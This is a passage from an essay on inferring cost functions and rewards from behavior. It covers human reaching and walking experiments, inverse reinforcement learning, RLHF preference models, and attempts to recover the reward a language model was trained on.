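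Theories that people move in ways that save effort have done worse in experiments where a robot pushes on a person's hand. In *The central nervous system does not minimize energy cost in arm movements* (2010), Kistemaker and colleagues asked people to reach while holding the robot's handle. They chose the robot's forces so that the path using the least energy was very different from the path people normally take. Even after long practice, people moved exactly as they had without the forces and used substantially more energy than they needed to.

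In *Optimal control of reaching includes kinematic constraints*, Mistry, Theodorou and colleagues (2013) applied a force that pushed people's hands off course and then back toward the target as they reached. People gradually brought their curved paths back toward the straight ones they had started with, even though letting the hand follow a curve would have taken less effort and still reached the target.

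Mistry and colleagues could explain this only by adding a penalty for leaving a desired path to the terms for accuracy and effort. The penalty fits the results but doesn't explain where the desired path comes from. If the researcher takes it from the person's earlier movements, it partly restates the behavior. Mistry's group suggests that people prefer a familiar path because it is safer when they are unsure about the forces. If that is the whole explanation, people should move toward the path that takes less effort as they learn the forces, but those in the 2010 experiment did not.

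*Direction-dependent arm kinematics reveal optimal integration of gravity cues* compares a cost that contains only jerk with one that adds the work done by the muscles. If people minimise jerk alone, they should spend the same share of a movement speeding up in every direction. If they also minimise work, they should let gravity help speed up downward movements and slow down upward ones. People's timing did depend on direction, which supports the cost that includes work. The size of the effect also helps estimate the relative weights of jerk and work, because the predicted differences between directions shrink as the weight on jerk increases.

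People seem to take advantage of gravity but not of a robot's forces, perhaps because they have had a lifetime to learn about gravity and only a laboratory session or so to learn about the robot. Or they may save effort in the timing of a movement but not in its path. A researcher who had tested only one of these forces would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about effort.

The possibility of a disturbance can also change how people move. In *Learning Personalised Human Sit-to-Stand Motion Strategies via Inverse Musculoskeletal Optimal Control*, Gordon, Christou and colleagues asked four people to stand up from a bench on a treadmill. In some trials the treadmill never moved. In others it had a 50 percent chance of jerking and making their feet slip. When people knew they might slip, they moved differently even if no slip came.

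The researchers refitted the weights for each situation. One person's weight on stability rose from 0.045 to 0.367 and another's from 0 to 0.209, while a third person's stayed at zero. Both increases are larger than the method's average error of 0.014 for that weight in simulations where the true weights were known. But the model did not include the chance of slipping, so the fit could only represent that risk as a stronger preference for stability. Someone whose priorities never changed would also stand up more carefully if they expected the floor to move. A model that included the risk might have predicted the careful movements from the original weights.

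### Why changing a cost tells more than recording longer

Extra recordings of the same task reduce the noise but still measure the same combination of unknowns. Deliberately changing the costs or the dynamics can make it possible to measure a different combination.

The robot experiments are a good illustration. Suppose a person's path to a target can bow sideways by y centimetres, and they minimise

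k y² + e(y − m)²

where k is the weight on moving straight, e is the weight on effort and m is the bow that takes the least effort. In ordinary reaching, m is 0, so the best path is straight for any k and e, and a thousand recordings reveal nothing about the balance between them. Now a robot changes m to 10. The best bow becomes 10e/(k + e), which is 5 centimetres if the weights are equal. If the person stays within half a centimetre of the straight line, e can be at most about one-nineteenth of k. A few trials are enough to learn this, provided that the person has discovered where the easier path lies.

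In everyday movement, many costs rise and fall together. Jerky movements also tend to need large, rapidly changing forces, so penalizing any of these predicts smooth movements. Experimenters can separate these costs by changing one and leaving the others alone. Kistemaker, Wong and Gribble (2014) did this in *The cost of moving optimally*. They used forces that changed which movement took the least effort but not which was smoothest. They also altered where people saw their hand, which changed how smooth the movement looked but not how much effort it took. People's movements did not match any of the effort or force costs they tested.

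Researchers can also measure a cost directly. In *The energetic basis for smooth human arm movements*, people swung their arms back and forth at different rates while researchers measured their energy use from the air they breathed out. The swings got smaller as the rate went up, which kept mechanical power constant. Any change in energy use therefore had to come from something other than mechanical work, such as the energy needed to change muscle force quickly. Measuring a cost this way doesn't require assuming that people minimise it, so researchers can use it to predict movements and test whether the predictions hold.

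Interventions can also test whether people minimise a cost at all. A rival account, the equilibrium point hypothesis, holds that the nervous system shifts the position at which the muscles' forces balance, and the arm follows. According to *The equilibrium point hypothesis revisited*, simulations based on this idea reproduce straight hand paths and bell-shaped speed curves, but so do models that minimise a cost. Fitting ordinary reaches therefore can't distinguish the two accounts. The paper argues that the way people gradually adapt to a robot's forces counts against the equilibrium account.

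### From one task to another

None of these studies uses weights inferred from one task to predict the same person's behavior in a quite different one. Carlisle and Kuo come closest, by comparing two separate models. They report that a similar value of time also explains how the duration and speed of reaches vary with distance, and they suggest that this value may be a lasting trait of a person.

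So far, the evidence is that costs of the same form suit walking and reaching. To test whether the same weights apply to both, researchers could estimate each person's c from their walks and use it to predict how long their reaches take, without fitting anything to the reaches. If the people who walk quickly also reach quickly, c may describe the person, but otherwise it describes only how they walk.

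### Re-optimising a learned reward in AI

The corresponding test in AI is to learn a reward in one environment, then use it to train a new agent in a changed version of that environment. If the agent scores well under the original reward, the learned reward has transferred.

A simple case shows how a reward can fail this test. A demonstrator stands in a corridor with a goal at the right-hand end and presses button A, which moves them right. An observer could infer a reward for being at the goal or a reward for pressing A, and an agent trained on either would behave perfectly there. If someone rewires the buttons so that A moves the agent left, only the reward for being at the goal still works, because the reward for pressing A depended on the old dynamics, in which A led to the goal.

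In 2018, Justin Fu and co-workers introduced adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, an early attempt to avoid this. They trained new agents on learned rewards after moving a wall in a simulated maze and after disabling two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. Rewards that depended only on the state transferred much better than rewards that also depended on the action. However, a person may care about actions themselves, for example because some are tiring, and a state-only reward can't represent that.

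Researchers more often test a learned reward in the environment where they learned it, and such a test would not catch the reward for pressing A. Mehrdad's 2025 and 2026 studies both used inverse reinforcement learning without changing the dynamics. Villin and colleagues, however, designed their 2026 method to transfer to new dynamics.

In *Inverse Optimal Control for Humanoid Locomotion*, Park and Levine recorded a person running on flat ground and used the recording to infer a reward for a simulated humanoid. They tested the reward by computing new runs on rough terrain and after a sideways push of 5,000 newtons lasting a tenth of a second. For comparison, they used a simple reward for staying close to the recorded run.

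After the push, the humanoid with the learned reward took a large step sideways to avoid falling. The humanoid with the simple reward slid sideways in the recorded poses, using implausibly large torques. Both did reasonably well on rough terrain, so the push was the harder test, although running over uneven ground might seem just as different from the original recording.

Some of the learned reward nearly copied the recording. One term penalised any departure of the arms from the recorded swing. Another held the forward speed near its recorded average, so the reward could not predict how the runner would choose a different speed. Park and Levine also judged the results by how realistic they looked. They had no recordings of the runner being pushed or crossing rough ground, so they could show that the sideways step was a plausible recovery but not that this person would have made it.

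## Whether the lessons carry over from movement to values

Motor researchers can measure a limb, fix a target and ask someone to reach for it 20 times, and they still disagree about which cost function the reach minimises. Someone trying to infer a person's values can rarely do any of this, so values seem at least as hard to infer as the cost functions of movement.

### The argument from the easier case

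The argument has three premises:

1. Movement is a favourable case. The physics is measurable, the tasks are short, people can repeat them many times, and experimenters can change the forces or the payments.
2. Researchers still struggle to identify the costs of movement.
3. People who try to infer values lack most of these advantages.

Movement is harder to study than values in some ways. Researchers can't question a limb, and they have to calculate its torques from noisy position data, whereas a choice between two job offers leaves a clear record. The search for movement cost functions has also sometimes gone well, as it did for four-finger pressing, where experimenters could choose tasks that met the conditions of a uniqueness theorem.

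The contrast in the third premise is greatest for important decisions. No equation describes how a job will affect the next ten years of someone's life, nobody chooses a career 20 times, and an experimenter can't alter a marriage to see what the couple will do. The contrast is weaker for small purchases, because a shop can change a price and see how thousands of people respond.

How far the lessons from movement apply to values depends on why it is hard to infer costs from movement. Some difficulties come from the inference itself and apply to values too: several costs fit the same behavior, the list of candidates may omit the true one, and a wrong model of how people choose can lead to inferring the wrong reward. Others come from facts about bodies, such as people's reluctance to take the low-effort path when a robot pushes on their hand, and may not apply to values.

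### Costs that are not preferences

Movement costs may not be preferences. Evolution may have shaped the nervous system to move limbs smoothly, or smoothness may be a by-product of how nerves and muscles work. Either way, a person's arm could minimise jerk without the person caring about jerk. If movement costs are not preferences, a weight on jerk that changes with walking speed is not evidence that people's values change as easily.

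This is a good objection to any argument based on how movement costs behave, but it doesn't affect the arguments about inference, because a fitting program solves the same equations whether the cost represents a wish or a reflex. It also suggests a further danger. If someone checks their phone 100 times a day and wishes they didn't, a program that fits a reward to this behavior will report that they value checking it.

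### When an equivalent reward is enough

An assistant that orders groceries only has to choose what the person would choose, so any reward that leads to the same order will do. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that ambiguity about the reward is harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same answer to the question being asked. Most common kinds of data meet this condition if the behavioral model is right and the task is to find the best policy in the environment where the machine learned the reward.

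Comparisons without noise are an exception, because they reveal only the order of a person's preferences. Knowing that someone prefers a beach holiday to a city break, and a city break to staying at home, doesn't tell us whether they would swap the city break for a coin toss between the other two.

The guarantee may no longer hold when a change in the environment alters the odds of an action's outcomes, because two reward functions that give the action the same average reward under the old odds may give it different averages under the new ones. Skalse and colleagues proved that, when rewards can depend on an action's outcome, a reward function that fits the old behavior perfectly can give any average reward to the actions whose odds have changed.

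The objection therefore holds for an assistant that repeats familiar tasks in a familiar world. Skalse and Abate make a similar distinction between imitating people, which doesn't require knowing their true preferences, and understanding them, which does. Even in a familiar task, correct predictions may not serve the person well. Freedman and colleagues describe a shopper who buys the expensive peanuts without noticing the cheaper bag. An assistant that predicts this shopper perfectly will keep buying the expensive ones.

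### What everyday behavior adds

In ordinary life, a person can be observed in thousands of situations rather than the one a laboratory task provides. Suppose Maya cycles to work. She may enjoy the exercise, want to save money or dislike crowded trains, and more records of her commute won't show which. If she also pays for a gym and takes taxis at night, saving money becomes a less likely explanation.

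Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two sources of data reduces ambiguity about the reward whenever each source can distinguish some rewards that the other can't. They also found that most sources leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, so they suggest collecting data from several. This is a reason to study everyday behavior, which takes place in many environments, rather than one laboratory task.

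But nobody controls what changes from day to day. Rain makes cycling less pleasant, slower and more dangerous all at once, so if Maya takes the train on a wet day, we learn little about which of these bothers her. Maya also changes. In her first month she may have taken the train only because she hadn't found a safe cycling route. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier methods that allow for people's mistakes still assume that their way of choosing stays fixed over time. Everyday records can rule out many explanations, but giving Maya a free train pass would reveal more about how money affects her choice than watching her for another year.

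### What people reveal when they compare

People can also say what they want, choose between alternatives and object to mistakes. AI developers already rely on this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two responses from a language model. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

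Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model of choice. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that a person picks response A over response B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

This is Boltzmann choice between two options, with β set to 1. If people pick A over B and B over C 75 percent of the time each, A's score must be about 2.2 above C's, and people should pick A over C 90 percent of the time, which a developer can check.

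Only differences between scores matter, because adding a constant to every score leaves the predicted picks unchanged (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*). The comparisons also have to connect the items. If people compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, the comparisons don't determine how a poem scores relative to a recipe. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) and *ResponseRank* (2025) both discuss this requirement.

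Within these limits, comparisons can reveal more than demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues considered people who compare stretches of behavior by their total reward, with Boltzmann noise of known size. With unlimited comparisons between stretches of every length, a researcher can determine the reward of every possible step, including the shaping terms that demonstrations in one environment leave hidden. This works because comparing a single step with no step measures that step's reward directly. If people compare only complete sequences that begin at the start, many shaping terms remain hidden. The result also depends heavily on the noise in people's comparisons having exactly the assumed form.

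### Why comparisons need their own behavioral model

Stating a preference is also a behavior, and people can do it in more than one way. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked people to compare clips of a vehicle in a simple game. Each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50.

Suppose that in one clip the vehicle makes two moves away from the goal and collects a coin, and in the other it makes two moves toward the goal and collects nothing. The totals are −1 and −2, so someone who adds up the points prefers the clip with the coin. Someone who judges the driving prefers the other clip, because the vehicle ends up four moves closer to the goal. Most methods assume that people add up the points. If the person is judging the driving instead, such a method will infer that they dislike coins,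 because both clips contain two moves and only the rejected one contains a coin.

The researchers could shift people toward either way of comparing without changing the game's rewards. Showing people the relevant totals, or training them to apply a rule, made their answers follow the chosen model closely. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect only in some settings. Developers can use these methods to collect answers that suit their algorithm, but the experiments show that stated preferences can change while the reward stays the same. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the two models mostly coincide when people compare single responses from a language model. The choice between them matters more when people compare longer sequences of actions.

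People may also miss the difference that matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes a comparison by the equation

ln [P(A over B) / P(B over A)] = η + β[R(A) − R(B)]

where R is the value the person would assign after careful thought. The number β now varies between comparisons and measures how much attention each one receives, while η represents any default leaning, such as a habit of picking the longer answer. An even split can therefore mean that two responses are equally good or that one contains a serious error that people didn't notice. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a tie.

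Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. In an example from Xing, responses A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. People pick A over B and A over C 52.5 percent of the time, and B over C 62 percent of the time because that difference is easy to see. They usually pick the better response in every pair, but if the pairs appear equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C. The reward model ranks B first because B's clear win over C raises its score more than two narrow wins raise A's.

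More picks of the same kind cannot solve this problem. Xing proved that any set of values can explain the picks, given suitable default leanings. Other measurements, such as response times, may help. In 31,854 trials, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single pick carried almost no information about the size of the difference between the bars (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried more (0.035 bits). People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Judging angles is simpler than judging values, but annotation platforms usually record response times already.

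Reward models also combine choices from many people. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. No set of scores can reproduce all three majorities. If each pair appears equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same score, even though nobody is indifferent between them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that a pooled score reflects a particular rule for combining people's judgments, not a neutral human preference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and co-workers that comparisons of two responses can't identify hidden types of annotator. Identifying them requires rankings of at least three responses.

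Xing looked for circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, in 15,001 votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. Circular patterns made up 4.2 percent of the weighted sum of squared log odds, compared with an average of 2.5 percent in simulations where each model had a single score (p = 0.008). The single-score model's misfit was small, at 0.0034 bits per vote, and the evidence for circular preferences weakened when ties counted as half a win (p = 0.06). Pooling different people and prompts could have produced the circular patterns, so they don't prove that attention caused them.

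Fitting the Bradley–Terry model produces scores even when the model is wrong. Pukdee and colleagues proved that the choices predicted from these scores are the closest match to the real ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The learned reward therefore depends on which pairs the developers chose to show. In a simulation that broke the model's assumptions, the average error in the predicted probabilities was still 6.6 percentage points after 131,072 comparisons, compared with 2.8 points when the assumptions held.

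The choice of comparisons also affects transfer. The same researchers trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them all on comparisons from one of them, UltraFeedback, with another reward model as the judge. The model trained on UltraFeedback was right 82 percent of the time, compared with 74 and 75 percent for the two trained on datasets that emphasise safety.

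Learning from comparisons still requires a correct model of the world. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) shows how errors in the dynamics model carry over into the learned reward when the learner can't observe the whole situation. Corrections also have to be interpreted, because a person who doesn't correct an assistant may approve of what it did, may not have noticed, or may not think the mistake worth mentioning.

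### Inferring what a language model was trained to do

Nobody knows a person's true reward, but researchers can train a language model on a known reward, infer a reward from its outputs and compare the inferred reward with the known one. They can also collect as many outputs as they need and keep a copy of the model from before training.

They even have a reasonable behavioral model. RLHF usually rewards high scores and penalises departures from the original model. The best policy for that objective gives response y a probability proportional to

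π₀(y | x) × e^(R(x, y)/β)

where π₀ is the original model's probability, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If training triples the probability of one response and leaves that of another unchanged, their rewards differ by β ln 3. As with comparisons, any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt remains unknown.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then fitted a reward to pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences. The inferred rewards classified 84 percent of test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 89 percent for the larger. These rewards slightly outperformed the original classifier at this task, so they must have disagreed with it on some sentences. Because the pairs already contrasted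 toxic with non-toxic sentences, the method was unlikely to infer a reward unrelated to toxicity.

The researchers saved 60 versions of the smaller model's inferred reward during fitting. Eight performed similarly well but assigned quite different values, some mainly punishing toxic text and others mainly rewarding non-toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits a task, but it is a weakness if the aim is to find out which reward the model was trained on.

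In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) kept a probability distribution over rewards instead of choosing one. They updated it over five rounds of data and retrained the original model with the average reward from different rounds. With the reward from round one, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing repetitive, broken-off text. With later rewards, toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward. The method was less accurate for helpfulness, where the inferred reward identified the trained model's response in about 73 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

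The distribution over candidate rewards can narrow around a wrong one if the true reward is not among them. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards, which are linear in fixed features, may be too simple for complex behavior.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *IR³*. They trained the language model Llama-2-7B with each of five known reward models. For each resulting model, they trained a network to distinguish its responses from the original model's, and used the network's scores as the inferred reward. The rank correlation between inferred and known rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the two rewards ranked 84 to 88 percent of pairs in the same order.

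They then trained the original model on each inferred reward. In 46 to 49 percent of comparisons, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to the one trained on the known reward, where 50 percent would mean no difference. This test is like predicting held-out trials of the same reach, because the starting model and training settings were the same. A method that copied the trained model without fitting a separate reward did slightly better, at 49.6 percent compared with 48.1, so matching the behavior is weak evidence for the reward. The direct comparison of rewards is stronger evidence, and it still shows disagreement on about one pair in seven. Beigi and colleagues say they don't need the exact reward, because they aim to find features that a model exploits, such as padding and repetition.

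Even a perfect match with the training reward wouldn't show what a model has learned to pursue. As with the buttons in the corridor, a difference between that reward and what the model pursues may appear only when the environment changes.

### Practices that transfer

Motor researchers' methods for checking a fitted cost function can be useful even where their findings about bodies don't apply. Suppose an assistant tries to infer how much Omar values his time. Omar pays $5 for a taxi that saves 10 minutes of walking, but turns down a $10 taxi that would save 15. If he cares only about time and money, he values an hour at between $30 and $40. The assistant should report that whole range, since every value in it fits his choices equally well.

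It should also test whether any value on its list fits. Suppose Omar refuses a $3 bus that would save 10 minutes, which implies he values an hour at less than $18. No single value of time now explains all three choices. The list may be missing something, such as a dislike of buses. A similar test for reward models is to check whether comparisons form a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

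Before adding a preference, the assistant should try different assumptions about what Omar believes. If he thinks taxis save twice as much time as they do, his taxi choices imply that he values his time at $15 to $20 an hour. His refusal to take the bus lowers the upper limit to $18, so a value of $15 to $18 explains all three choices without assuming that he dislikes buses.

The two explanations predict different behavior once Omar learns how long the taxi really takes. He would stop paying $5 to save 10 minutes if he had overestimated the taxi's speed, but would keep taking it if he dislikes buses. The assistant should write down both predictions before he chooses, and claim to have found what he values only if one prediction succeeds and the other fails.

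No one can run a test like this on a decision such as whether to have children. In such cases the assistant should keep every explanation that fits, and if those explanations would lead to different actions, it should ask the person before acting.
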